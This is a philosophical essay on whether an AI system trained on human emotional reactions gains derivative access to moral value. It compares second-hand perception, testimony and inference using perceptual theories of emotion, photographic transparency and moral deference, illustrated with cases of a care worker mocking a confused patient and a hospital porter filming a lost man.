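# Whether AI trained on human emotional reactions gains derivative access to moral value

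## The question and the theory of emotion behind it

The perceptual theory of emotion is the view that emotions are, or are closely like, perceptual experiences of value. On this view, people perceive danger through fear and injustice through indignation. Philosophers developed the theory with humans and animals in mind, but it bears on AI because engineers can train a system to predict people's emotional reactions to events, even though the system presumably has none of its own. If human emotions are perceptions of value, a system that learns from them might gain some indirect access to value, or it might learn only how people react.

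Suppose a care worker in a nursing home mimics a confused patient's questions to make a colleague laugh, and the people who see it feel indignation. Many others have seen or read about similar acts and reported what they felt, and a developer has trained a system on those reports. The system now receives a description of a new act that nobody has reacted to yet, in which a hospital porter sends a confused man down the wrong corridor and films him as he wanders. It classifies the porter's act as wrong. Hardly anyone would disagree, but it is an open question whether the system has access to the wrongness itself through the human reactions it was trained on.

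### From the act to the verdict

Four steps lead from the mockery to the verdict on the porter, and something can be lost at each. First, the cruelty of the act has to produce the indignation. If the perceptual theory is right and the emotion is fitting, meaning that its object merits it, the witness is then aware of the cruelty. But people also feel indignant because they are tired or dislike the care worker, and they overlook cruelty they have grown used to. Second, the witness records the emotion by ticking "angry" or marking five on a seven-point scale. The record doesn't contain the feeling itself, and it usually omits the detail that provoked it. Third, training adjusts the system until its outputs match the records, so the system learns a relation between descriptions of acts and reports of reactions. Fourth, someone, or the system, moves from "people would be indignant at this" to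 "this is wrong". That move needs a bridge premise, a claim that connects the predicted reaction with wrongness, and no record of a feeling contains one.

A correlation can survive all four steps. If cruelty regularly produces indignation, and indignation regularly produces the same kind of report, the system's verdicts will tend to correlate with cruelty. That is useful, but it does not amount to awareness. Tree rings also correlate with past rainfall, though trees are not aware of the weather.

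On the perceptual theory, the witnesses in the nursing home have first-hand access to value, meaning that they are aware of it through their own response. Derivative access is any route to value that depends on the first-hand access of others. The system's relation to the wrongness might take one of three forms. It might be second-hand perception, in which the system is aware of the wrongness through other people's emotions, somewhat as a viewer sees a street through a camera. It might be something like testimony, in which people have in effect told the system what is wrong and its verdict depends on what they told it. Or it could be inference, in which the system treats predicted reactions as evidence and uses a bridge premise to reach a moral conclusion from them.

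Much depends on whether anyone is reacting to the event being judged. A device in the nursing home that read the faces and voices of those present and alerted the manager when it detected indignation would be a relay. If the patient and the care worker turned out to share an old joke, and the patient was laughing too, the onlookers would feel no indignation and the relay would send no alert. Its output would depend on the value of this act, through somebody's live response to it. A reaction predictor, such as the system that judged the porter, has no onlookers. It estimates from a description how people would react, based on responses to other acts and the assumption that this one resembles them. It will therefore flag the shared joke as cruelty unless the description mentions the joke and the training data contained cases in which such a thing mattered.

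### Emotions as perceptions of value

In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona (2021) states the theory's core claim, that emotional experiences essentially involve felt representations of value that are not beliefs. Milona illustrates this with a case from Sabine Döring that is close to the nursing home case. Someone sees a caretaker punish a toddler harshly and feels indignation. Döring holds that the punishment seems unjust to that person in their indignation, just as a cat on a mat seems to be actually there to someone who perceives it.

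The main argument for the theory is an analogy between emotions and sensory experiences, which Tappolet (2016) develops in *Emotion and Perception*. Both are conscious states with a feel to them. Neither is under direct control, so a witness can no more decide to be indignant than decide to see snow as orange. Both normally arise in response to how things are, but both can be wrong, which is why people criticise someone's fear of a harmless spider. Both can also persist against better judgment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to a viewer who knows they are equal, and a person can still fear a tiger she knows is behind iron bars. Neither is the conclusion of an inference. Both vary by degrees with their objects, so a furious bull merits more fear than a mildly irritated cow. Tappolet adds that an emotion can represent a value without the person having the concept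 of that value. Someone can feel shame, and thereby represent something as shameful, without having the concept of the shameful.

Tappolet concedes that emotions differ from sense perception in many ways. There is no sense organ for value. An emotion needs a "cognitive base", since one has to see, hear, remember or imagine the dog in order to fear it. Emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, they push people to act, and they shift with moods, goals and upbringing in a way that eyesight mostly does not. She responds by adopting a liberal account of what counts as perception. Whether or not that justifies calling emotions perceptions, the influence of mood and upbringing is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to pass them on to an AI, because the records of people's reactions reflect that influence too.

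Most perceptualists also hold that the feeling and the representation of value are inseparable. Robert Roberts, whom Milona quotes, compares fear with seeing a house: the threat appears to the frightened person in the feeling, as the house appears to the viewer in the visual experience. On Milona's reading, every perceptualist has to accept something like this, so nobody can describe what anger is like without mentioning a wrong. A record of indignation would then omit the feeling in which the injustice appeared, and a system without feelings could not restore it. How serious the omission is depends on phenomenal grasp, the understanding of a property that comes from having an experience in which it is manifest.

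Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, makes a similar claim about affect, by which he means being drawn to things or repelled by them. He sets emotions aside because they typically come later. He argues that people without appropriate affect are "aspect-blind" and miss the exact way in which this person is charming or that scene horrific. On his view, such values, like the colour cherry red, are open only to someone who has encountered them. Johnston starts from letters of recommendation, where formulaic praise, the sort of thing admirers generally say, fails to convince because it gives no sign that the writer has noticed anything in particular. A reaction predictor is designed to produce what people generally feel, so Johnston's view suggests that it would give a passable general verdict on the porter but poorly capture what was distinctively nasty about the filming. However, a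 model that has learned from enough detailed praise can write detailed praise, so the detail would no longer show that anyone was moved.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton doubts that emotions are literally perceptions but defends a related view, "emotional intuitionism", according to which moral experiences consist of emotions. For Hutton, a moral experience is whatever state a person bases a new moral belief on when the belief comes from neither inference nor rational intuition. Hutton argues for the view by varying a case from Richard Werner. Fred, a utilitarian who has thought through what his theory implies about slavery, watches the television series *Roots* and gives up the theory. Barney starts with the same beliefs, watches the same scenes and understands what the characters think and suffer, but he lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Hutton sees no reason to expect Barney to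 change his mind, and cites evidence that people with this deficit struggle to make their own moral judgments unless they have rules to apply. Wilma reads the novel instead, so she sees none of the events, but she is as moved as Fred and also changes her mind.

In all three cases, the change of mind goes with the emotion, as emotional intuitionism predicts. But the cases are imaginary, and what Barney would do is partly a question for psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) discusses the work of Joshua May, who thinks that failures of reasoning explain psychopaths' moral judgments better than a lack of emotion does.

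Hutton's most useful character for this question is Mr. Jaded, a teacher. After years in the classroom, he recognises rudeness unfailingly but no longer feels anything about it, and he cannot state the principles he uses. He may still have faint emotions that he fails to notice. Or he may be inferring, either by applying tacit principles that his earlier emotional experiences taught him or by comparing each new case with old ones that once made him angry. If he is inferring, the reaction predictor resembles him quite closely, because it also handles new cases using old ones that somebody reacted to emotionally. Mr. Jaded had those earlier emotions himself, however, and it is not obvious how much that matters if the judgments are equally good. Hutton allows that people like Barney can know by reasoning or testimony that it is wrong to hurt animals. So emotional intuitionism allows that someone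 who feels nothing can have moral knowledge, and denies only that this knowledge comes from moral experience.

### Why emotions would be evidence

If indignation presents the mockery as unjust, it gives the witness a reason to believe that it is, just as glimpsing the cat gives a reason to believe that the cat is there. Tappolet calls such beliefs prima facie justified, meaning that they are justified unless there is reason to doubt them. On her view, emotions make people aware of value only in favourable circumstances. Milona's earlier *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* (2016) defends a stronger thesis, that all substantive knowledge of value ultimately depends on emotion, as empirical knowledge depends on perception.

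András Szigeti objects that emotions are heuristics, quick and often useful mental shortcuts. For instance, people tend to decide how severely to punish a wrongdoer by how outraged they are. Szigeti argues that emotion can hardly be the final authority on value, since an emotion can persist even when the person feeling it rightly judges it unwarranted. Milona replies that the same reasoning would deny perception its authority. Illusions persist too, but people correct them using other perceptions, and they can likewise correct an emotion using background beliefs that rest on earlier emotions. This reply shows that emotion could be the final authority despite persistent errors, but it doesn't establish that the correcting beliefs all come from emotion, which a rationalist will dispute.

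If Milona is right, a machine with no emotions can gain substantive knowledge of value only by drawing on the emotions of others. If Szigeti is right, there is another way to gain access to value, and a machine might use it without learning from anyone's emotions.

A further complication arises even if the perceptual theory is entirely correct. The witness's evidence is the injustice as it appears to her. Someone who merely learns that she was indignant has different evidence, a fact about her. A training set consists of many such second-hand facts.

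### Three denials

Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, argues that every kind of perception has a modality, a particular way of representing things, such as seeing or hearing, and that emotion has none. The five senses cannot supply one, since people who are blind and deaf can still be afraid. The remaining candidate is feeling, but Whiting says the edgy sensation in a frightened person's guts and limbs does not itself present anything as dangerous. Similarly, when someone feels smug at having built a house, Whiting attributes the smugness to a compound of a pleasant feeling and the thought "I built it", and holds that the feeling alone represents nothing. Whiting also rules out hidden content, because a conscious feeling simply is the way it appears. Whiting and Roberts give opposite reports of what emotions are like from the inside, and neither offers an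 independent way to check them.

If Whiting is right, the humans in the chain do not perceive value, or at least not through emotion. The system then has no human perception of value to perceive through, so second-hand perception is impossible. Testimony and inference remain possible, because a compound like the smugness includes thoughts, which can be true and can be recorded.

Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire hold that the evaluative content comes from outside the emotion. Hutton groups them with philosophers who think an emotion always rests on a prior state that already represents the value, and thinks Jonathan Mitchell has refuted this view. If the view were true, the witness would first take the mockery to be cruel by some means other than indignation, and then feel indignant. A system trained on indignation would be learning from an effect of that prior state. It might learn as well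 or better from records of the prior state itself, if anyone could collect them.

*How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (Müller 2017) gives the most detailed version of this thought. One can sensibly ask for a person's reasons for being angry, but not for her reasons for perceiving or noticing something. Müller thinks that anger makes sense only as a response to something that already seems offensive. It would be incoherent to say that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him. If the remark is offensive and Sam has grasped this, he grasped it before he was angry, so his anger cannot be how he grasps it. If he has not grasped it, his anger is a response to a defective impression and gives him no access either. Müller concludes that emotions acknowledge values of which people are already aware.

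Milona replies that, strictly speaking, people are always angry for no reason. On this view, when people talk about reasons for anger, they are really talking about reasons for the beliefs and choices that cause it. Milona grants that this departs from ordinary speech and may be a weakness of the view.

Derivative access is still possible on Müller's account, but it involves an extra step. Indignation would be a sign that someone had already apprehended the cruelty, and that sign can be absent. A nurse at the end of a double shift may recognize the care worker's cruelty and feel nothing. Müller adds that the prior awareness need not be conscious, and that people can often notice what they were responding to only after they have expressed the emotion. In that case, a report of indignation may carry information about the act that the witness could not have given if asked for her opinion.

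### What the system learns from

Reports of felt emotion are only one kind of training material, and the other kinds are further removed from anything anyone felt. Even reports about emotion differ in this way. A volunteer who reads a two-line description and says how angry it would make her may be predicting her anger rather than feeling it, unlike the visitor who writes down her indignation at the mockery.

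A moral judgment ("that was wrong") may come from indignation or from the staff handbook, and Barney could supply it. Emotions and judgments can also conflict, as Tappolet's persisting emotions show, so systems trained on feelings and systems trained on judgments should sometimes disagree about the same act. A preference rating differs from both because a person typically compares two answers from a model and picks the better one. She reacts to a piece of writing about the mockery, and she may prefer it because it is clear or polite.

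Ordinary text mixes a daughter's account of her father's last year in the home with disciplinary codes, novels and jokes at the expense of confused old people. The philosopher Lazar (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks it clear that language models pick up some deep moral understanding by learning to predict the next word of internet text, but finds this puzzling because the text contains so much bad moral reasoning. Text can be enough for a human reader, as it was for Wilma because she was moved by what she read. She had nothing else, and on Hutton's account her experience was as good as Fred's.

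The perceptual theory therefore applies directly only to data that record emotions. If the data are judgments, ratings or text, anyone who claims derivative access also has to show that emotions underlie enough of them to make a difference.

### Competence without feeling

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views that give emotions and desires a leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four kinds. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions explain why people have the moral thoughts they have. Judgment sentimentalists hold that moral judgments are at least partly made up of emotional responses, or are about them. Metaphysical sentimentalists hold that moral facts have to do with emotional responses, and epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions are central to moral justification or understanding. A philosopher can accept any one of these views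 and reject the others.

Lazar believes that current AI systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and asks whether moral competence in a system that is not sentient would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. Competence here means the ability to recognise, understand and act on moral reasons, although Lazar's research has so far dealt mostly with the first two. The converse question is whether sentimentalism would gain support if a model's moral judgments went together with internal circuits that work like emotions.

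Lazar leaves both questions open, and the answers differ for the four kinds of sentimentalism. A machine that made genuine moral judgments without feeling anything would refute the view that such judgments consist of feelings, though a defender of the view will say that the machine's outputs merely look like judgments. Metaphysical sentimentalism would be unaffected, since the wrongness of the mockery could depend on human responses no matter who or what detects it. Circuits that work like emotions would mainly support explanatory sentimentalism. They would support epistemic sentimentalism only if people learn about value through what an emotion does, and Roberts thinks they learn about it through how the emotion feels.

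The natural way for epistemic sentimentalists to answer the charge that competent machines refute their view is to appeal to derivative access, the idea that a system judges well because it learned from creatures that feel. This defence would fail if a system became equally competent by learning from material that human emotion had not shaped. Such material seems hard to find, since people's feelings have influenced even their laws and staff handbooks.

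## Whether the system perceives value at second hand

The boldest claim anyone could make for the system is that it perceives value at second hand, because it would then perceive the cruelty itself as well as learn facts about how people feel. The idea has a model in the philosophy of photography. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) argues that people see through photographs to the things photographed, so someone who looks through an old family album literally sees her dead relatives. If a camera can extend sight to people who died a century ago, perhaps human emotions can extend awareness of value to a machine that has no emotions of its own.

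### Seeing through photographs

Walton reaches this conclusion by small steps. People see through spectacles, mirrors and telescopes, so it is hard to deny that a guard sees a burglar on a closed-circuit monitor, or that fans at home see the match in a live broadcast. A delayed broadcast shows a match that is already over, and a photograph also shows something past. Walton finds no point in this series at which people stop seeing the object. But he excludes paintings and drawings, and his reasons for doing so provide the conditions that any extension of perception would have to meet.

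A photograph depends on its scene, so it would look different if the person in it had smiled instead of frowning. A careful portrait also depends on its sitter, but only through what the painter believed about the sitter's face. A camera records whatever is in front of it, so a photograph can include a stray chicken or dirty dishes that the photographer never noticed. Walton also requires the medium to preserve real similarities. He imagines a machine that registers the light from a scene and prints a description. The printout doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, but someone who reads it does not see the scene. A reader can confuse a house with a hearse because the words are alike, whereas someone looking at a house, or at a picture of one, is more likely to confuse it with a barn, which looks similar.

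Critics reply that photographs leave out where things are. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll held that a person sees an object only if she can tell roughly where it is in relation to herself. Walton answered with the example of a carnation seen through a long series of mirrors. The viewer has no idea in which direction it lies, but all sides agree that people see things in mirrors. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin repair the objection by replacing the requirement about the viewer's beliefs with one about the process that produces her visual experience. That process must carry information about where the object is relative to her. Information here means an objective probabilistic link, such as a working thermometer has with the temperature of its own room but not with that of another room that happens to be equally warm. The mirrors carry information about the carnation's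 position, even if the viewer cannot work it out, because moving the flower would change the image. A photograph carries none, because its image stays the same when the viewer carries it across the room. Live video also fails, because moving the monitor twenty feet on a longer cable would not change the picture.

Cohen and Meskin therefore call photographs "spatially agnostic informants", which carry information about how things look but not about where they are. Mizrahi (2021) defends Walton in *Seeing Through Photographs*. Part of the disagreement is about the word "see". Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, is unsure whether the word applies to photographs without qualification, but points out that photographs are still like ordinary sight, and unlike paintings, in that no artist's beliefs come between the viewer and the object. So even if Cohen and Meskin are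 right, it would be a substantial result if a machine's relation to value were like a viewer's relation to a street in a photograph.

### Reading the onlookers

The relay, which reads the onlookers' faces and voices, is the better candidate for perceiving value at second hand, because its output depends on the particular act they are reacting to.

Independence from belief is harder to establish, because the relay works through people who have beliefs. If the perceptual theory is right, the onlookers' indignation presents the act as cruel whether or not they believe that it is. The relay could then pick up cruelty that nobody in the room had acknowledged, much as a camera records things the photographer didn't notice. For example, a nurse who has told herself that the teasing is harmless may still look appalled. If Müller is right, however, her anger responds to an earlier impression that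 the act is offensive, and the relay can be no better than that impression.

Emotional reactions also have different histories. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, describes a woman called Julia who believes, through a faulty inference, that homosexuality is wrong. When she sees two men kiss, this belief makes the kiss look wrong to her. Hutton holds that the experience gives her no justification, because everything moral in it came from the unjustified belief. He contrasts such cases with that of George Orwell, who wrote that he had never realised what it means to put a healthy man to death until he saw a condemned prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell learned something that he had not already believed, and Hutton proposes that an emotion had shaped what he saw. A device that relayed both reactions would pass on a mistaken belief from Julia, if her face showed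 disgust, and something closer to a perception from Orwell, with nothing in its output to distinguish the two.

Reading involuntary facial expressions has one advantage over using questionnaires, because the device's output does not depend on onlookers' beliefs about their own feelings, as it would if they had to press a button whenever they felt indignant.

The relay does less well at preserving similarities. According to *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, people can see joy or grief in a face without inferring it, but they can also mistake tears of happiness for tears of sadness. A relay could make the same mistake, or could confuse indignation at the mockery with disgust at the smell of a blocked drain, although no onlooker would confuse the mockery itself with a drain. The relay's errors follow resemblances between faces, just as the errors of someone reading Walton's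 printout follow resemblances between words.

A bare alert also preserves very little. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton discusses Edwin Martin's objection that seismographs work as mechanically as cameras, yet nobody sees an earthquake through one. A device that only lights a lamp is like the seismograph. A device that conveyed pity from one onlooker, embarrassed laughter from another and anger that rose as the teasing went on would be closer to a picture.

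The relay fails Cohen and Meskin's condition, since the manager would receive the same alert wherever she was. This hardly matters for indignation, because the mockery is equally wrong from every position. It matters more for fear, which presents a loose gorilla as dangerous to the person who is afraid. A relay of that person's fear would not show whether the gorilla was a danger to anyone receiving it.

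### When nobody has reacted yet

The reaction predictor works from a written description of the hospital porter's act and records of how people responded emotionally to other acts, rather than from a live response.

The predictor is like someone looking at a painting, because what the description contains depends on what its writer noticed and believed. If the writer missed that the porter was filming, the predictor has no stray detail from which to infer it. A developer could remove this weakness by supplying video instead, but the emotional reactions the predictor learned from would still be reactions to other acts.

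Magnus examines a similar case with image generators, which also learn from records and produce something new. He asked one for a portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln. Magnus's own beliefs about Lincoln's face did not affect the result. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the image would probably look different, because the generator had learned from photographs of him. In this respect the image resembles a photograph more than a painting. But when Magnus misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the likeness largely disappeared. That error depended on spelling, and sight has no comparable errors, so Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

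The face in the image depends on Lincoln's face, but the image does not depend on any occasion when Lincoln wore such a hat. Similarly, the predictor's verdict depends on past cruelties that people reacted to, but nobody's reaction makes it depend on what was cruel about this porter's act. At best, the predictor would perceive the old cruelties at second hand and construct a verdict on the new one from them.

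The predictor can also make mistakes because of wording. A report that a porter "left the patient in stitches" might describe a joke or an injury, and a predictor could choose the wrong meaning when no witness could. But a human reader could make the same mistake, so this weakness comes from relying on text, not from a lack of feeling.

### The parity reply

A sceptic might object more simply that the predictor does not detect wrongness, because it responds only to words such as "wrong corridor" and "filmed", or to patterns of pixels, and none of these is a value.

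Philosophers have raised almost the same objection to human emotion, because every emotion depends on a prior awareness of its object, called its cognitive base. In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar examine Ralph Wedgwood's argument that this dependence prevents emotions from giving people direct access to value in particular cases. In one example, a mother finds other children mocking and pushing her son at school and becomes angry. Wedgwood can explain her anger by what she sees and believes about the children's behaviour, described without evaluation, and her disposition to become angry at such behaviour. The injustice itself plays no part in the explanation. In ordinary sight, by contrast, the property a person sees normally helps to cause the experience. Wedgwood concludes that emotions give access most directly to general truths about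 value, and to particular cases only through beliefs about those cases or experiences of them.

Milona and Naar reply that Wedgwood stops the explanation too early. When someone looks at the round mouth of a jar from above and then from an angle, different patterns of light reach her eyes, but she sees it as round both times. An explanation that cited only one exact pattern of light would leave out the roundness, which her experience depends on. Similarly, the mother would have been just as angry if the children had been taunting her son for being tall, so her anger does not depend on the push in particular. It depends on her seeing something of a certain type, and she might well have seen nothing of that type if there had been no reason to help him or to retaliate. In that sense, the reason helps to cause her anger, as the jar's roundness helps to cause the visual experience.

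One can say the same of the predictor. It might have given the same verdict if the porter had hidden the man's glasses or imitated his walk. Descriptions of these acts need not share any particular words, but the acts are all cruel, and training has made the predictor respond to them alike. Anyone who argues that the predictor can't be sensitive to wrongness because it works from non-evaluative features therefore needs to explain why the mother is different. Hutton's account of emotion strengthens the comparison, since it holds that a justified emotion requires only some non-moral information and a fitting response to it, with no prior justified moral belief. The predictor has non-moral information, though it responds with a classification rather than an emotion.

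This parity has limits. The acts that people react to as cruel are not always the cruel ones, and where they differ, the system learns to predict the reactions. The mother's dispositions also have a history, but Milona and Naar suggest that basic emotions evolved to respond to signs of value, and they use this to explain how emotions come to represent value at all. Engineers, by contrast, built the predictor to match people's reports. A defender could answer that a ruler copied from another ruler still measures length, even if the person who copied it cared only about matching the marks. That answer is good but limited, because the copy also inherits any faults in the original, and comparing the two rulers will never reveal them.

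The predictor can judge acts that never took place, where there is no cruelty to perceive. This need not be a defect, since people also feel indignant about imaginary cruelty. Milona and Naar think it implausible to treat all such indignation as illusion, because it is often fitting. They propose that the content of an emotion varies with the mental state behind it. Indignation at an act one sees presents the act as wrong, while indignation at an act one imagines presents it as something that would be wrong. The predictor's estimate is also hypothetical, but it is a claim about people, that they would be indignant if they saw the porter, and it could be true even if their indignation would be misplaced.

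Milona and Naar also apply Walton's idea of transparency to emotion, in a way that rules out moral perception for some humans as well as for the predictor. They recommend that perceptualists accept that an emotion immediately justifies a moral belief only if the state behind it came from the emotion's object mechanically, without passing through anyone's beliefs. Seeing the act qualifies, and they argue that genuine memory can too, but a belief acquired from another person's report does not. So a woman who reads about the porter and feels indignant has to infer that he acted wrongly, using her emotion and her belief about what happened as premises. On this view she does not perceive the wrongness of his act, even though the indignation is her own. If a predictor's training data came from volunteers who read two lines and said how they would feel, the volunteers had no perception of an actual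 wrong to pass on. At most, some of them imagined the scene vividly enough to recognise that such an act would be wrong.

### Knowing and grasping

Even if the system's verdicts depended on value in the right way, the system might still not grasp value. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, distinguishes knowing a fact from grasping it, and begins with Mary, a character invented by Frank Jackson who has lived all her life in a black-and-white world. Mary can know from her reading that a particular tomato is red. She can draw inferences about redness, for instance that anything red is coloured, and defer to other people about which things are red. But she does not fully grasp what it is for something to be red until she sees a ripe tomato. Kauppinen adds an alien that can recognise how surfaces reflect light but has no colour experience, so it would not grasp redness as people do,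 however well it sorted tomatoes.

Following Michael Strevens, Kauppinen says that a true belief needs a certain security to be knowledge and a certain perspicacity to be grasp. Mary gains phenomenal grasp when she sees the tomato and what it is to be red becomes manifest in her experience. People born blind are real-life counterparts of Mary, and they can learn a good deal about colour from others.

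To extend this to value, Kauppinen claims that values are essentially connected with reasons for action, so that if something is disgusting, there is a reason to avoid contact with it. An experience that made such a property manifest would have to feel positive or negative and direct the person towards some response. Kauppinen argues that emotional experiences do this. Fear of a loose gorilla, for example, directs a person to get away and to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a presumptively decisive reason to do so, which means a reason to act on unless there are weighty considerations against it. He cannot think of any other state with these features, apart from similar feelings such as attraction and aversion.

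Kauppinen's main example comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean, an embittered former convict, steals an orphan boy's only money. He knows at once that this is wrong but ignores it. The wrongness becomes clear to him only later, when he lies awake in guilt and shame. Kauppinen holds that if Jean had tried to make amends with no more feeling than he would have doing his taxes, he would not have phenomenally grasped the wrongness. Kauppinen also argues that people fail to grasp value when their feelings fail to respond to it. In a study by Kogut and Ritov, people were willing to give more towards treatment for one named child than towards the same treatment for a group of eight. People correspondingly find it hard to grasp how much worse it is for many to suffer than for one.

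Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, reports a similar intuition that someone who has never felt amusement does not really know what an amusing thing is, no matter how much others have told him. On Vanello's account, this person lacks a distinctive kind of knowledge. Kauppinen's description is more open to the possibility that a machine could have knowledge of value, because he allows ordinary knowledge of value without phenomenal grasp.

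Kauppinen once defended a view close to the perceptual theory but now rejects it. He makes the same point as Müller about reasons for anger, and adds that an angry person cannot settle the matter by citing the anger, as an eyewitness can by saying "I saw it!" He therefore thinks emotion helps people understand value but doubts that it justifies beliefs about value. If he is right, humans have no emotional perception of value for the system to borrow, and the records cannot give it the understanding that humans gain from emotion. If Mary had ticked a box marked "red" on first seeing a tomato, the tick would not help the next person in a black-and-white room to understand what red looks like.

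The system's verdicts may still be correct. Mary's belief about the tomato is true, and it is justified if her books are reliable. Kauppinen says that psychopaths may know they have wronged someone even if they cannot feel guilt, but he predicts that they will have trouble in novel situations because they do not fully understand what wrongness is. The alien gives us reason to doubt that this lack of understanding would cause such trouble on its own, since it could recognise a new red fruit as easily as a familiar one. But the alien detects reflectance directly, whereas the predictor has learned which acts people react to. The predictor is more like Mary with a long list of things that people have called red and some skill at extending it. Only tests on unfamiliar cases could establish how far that skill goes.

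The alien would have an advantage in cases like that of the eight children, where feeling is a poor guide to numbers. It could recognise value without relying on feeling, so it might rank the eight above the one. A predictor trained on donors' sympathy would learn to expect more sympathy for the one.

Grasping why an act is wrong may matter more for acting on a correct verdict than for reaching one. Kauppinen thinks that when people feel the wrongness of an act, they find it harder to explain away. His example is a person who is sure it would be wrong to cut off water and power to a million people on the enemy side, but who still looks for a loophole because he feels nothing about the number. A system without feelings would lack this safeguard, though whether it needs one depends on whether anything would lead it to look for loopholes.

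The argument that the system's understanding is incomplete rests on Kauppinen's explicit assumption that if people can grasp a property through experience, fully grasping it requires that experience. An opponent could hold instead that grasping a property means being able to draw the right inferences about it, and that experience merely helps people acquire this ability. On that view, a system that could explain why the porter's act was wrong, and how different facts would change the verdict, might grasp its wrongness without feeling anything. Kauppinen's view rules this out and implies that representations of emotion inside a model would make no difference unless feeling accompanied them.

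### How much of perception the predictor has

| Feature of perception | Relay | Reaction predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the value of this very act through someone's response to it | Yes, if the onlookers' emotions are fitting | No, the responses were to other acts |
| Does not depend on anyone's beliefs | Only if the onlookers' emotions do not come from their moral beliefs | Rarely, since people write the descriptions and the reports |
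| Makes mistakes that follow real similarities | Partly, but it also confuses similar faces | Partly, but it also confuses similar wordings |
| Carries information about location relative to the perceiver | No | No |
| Makes value manifest in a feeling | Only to the onlookers | No |

The predictor shares some of the features that led Tappolet to compare emotions with sensory experiences. Its output can vary by degrees from case to case, it can be wrong, and it need not derive a verdict from a stated principle. If the reactions it learned from were mostly fitting, it may also detect cruelty reliably. But it detects the porter's cruelty only because his act resembles earlier ones that people reacted to, so it recognises a familiar kind of act without perceiving that this one is wrong.

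## Whether the system knows value by something like testimony

A man who sees no colours can learn from his wife that his jumper is red, and he can then tell someone else. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. If people can pass on moral knowledge in the same way, a system without emotions might get it from the people whose reactions it learned from, and its users might get it from the system. These two steps need separate treatment, because users might learn something from the system even if nobody in the data had told the system anything.

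### From the witness to the record

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe what someone tells her. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) distinguishes three answers. According to reductionists, the hearer needs independent reasons, such as past experience, to think the speaker reliable. On the assurance view, the speaker gives her word, and the relationship this creates, rather than evidence, entitles the hearer to believe her. On the inheritance view, the speaker passes on the evidence that justified her own belief.

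A visitor who sees the care worker mock the confused patient might flush, cry out "That's vile!", tick "angry" on a researcher's form, or write that the mockery was wrong. Her flush is a sign of her feeling, as smoke is a sign of fire, but she asserts nothing by it. Her cry is closer to an assertion, though she may just be venting. When she ticks "angry", she does assert something, and the researchers can take her word for it, but she has told them only about herself and not about the care worker. Only her written judgment is plainly testimony that the act was wrong.

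This limits what the inheritance view can offer. A tick passes on at most the visitor's evidence that she is angry, not whatever evidence her anger gives her about the act.

None of these people was addressing the system, but that may not matter. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) points out that some philosophers count private diaries as testimony, including Sylvia Plath's, which was published after her death. That example comes from the epistemologist Jennifer Lackey. On her account, an act of communication is testimony to something if the speaker reasonably intends its content to convey that information, or if someone can reasonably take its content to convey it. The second condition covers the diary and perhaps the visitor's cry. The assurance view is harder to apply to a diary, because a diarist doesn't give anyone her word.

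All three views face a further difficulty. Even explicit moral testimony in the data is about acts that people have already judged, and nobody has judged the porter's. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference broadly enough that nobody has to speak. To defer is to form and sustain a belief because somebody believes it, and one could learn what they believe from a brain scanner. One could even defer to a belief that one will hold in the future. On this definition, the system might defer to the judgment that people would make about the porter, provided that it has beliefs at all, but it would have to forecast that judgment first. Testimony could therefore account for what the system knows about the mockery, but the system would need to infer from this what to believe about the porter.

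### Deferring to someone's feelings

A feeling that asserts nothing may still be a good guide. *A Plea for Moral Deference* (Sreenivasan 2015) defends following the moral judgment, and sometimes the feelings, of people who are exemplars of a virtue. In one example, a man with a tiny flat and a baby has a poor cousin who needs somewhere to stay. He could put the cousin on the floor, pay for a hotel, or ask a friend with more room, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she says the friend's couch would be perfectly good. He accepts this solely because she is reliable, without seeing why she is right. Sreenivasan thinks he may do so if he knows that Gina is a better judge of such matters than he is.

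In *Emotion and Virtue*, Sreenivasan argues that emotion is central to the reliability of moral exemplars. Exemplars of compassion judge well because they have a modified form of the ordinary sympathy trait. The chapter *Moral Deference and the Proto-authority of Affect* extends the case for deference to include the exemplar's feelings. Her advice has authority partly because her emotional response to the situation already has a kind of authority, which the chapter calls "proto-authority". If Gina winced at the idea of the cousin sleeping on the floor, her reaction would give the host some guidance before Gina said anything.

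The extension works only if Gina's emotions help her judge. If Müller is right about emotions, her wince may only show that she has already noticed something. In *Virtue and its moral psychology*, Sreenivasan (2025) replies to Roger Crisp and Julia Driver, who defend "black box" theories, which give emotion a marginal role in virtue. Someone who held such a theory could still defer to Gina, but would have less reason to watch her face or to deny that a machine without feelings could be as good a judge.

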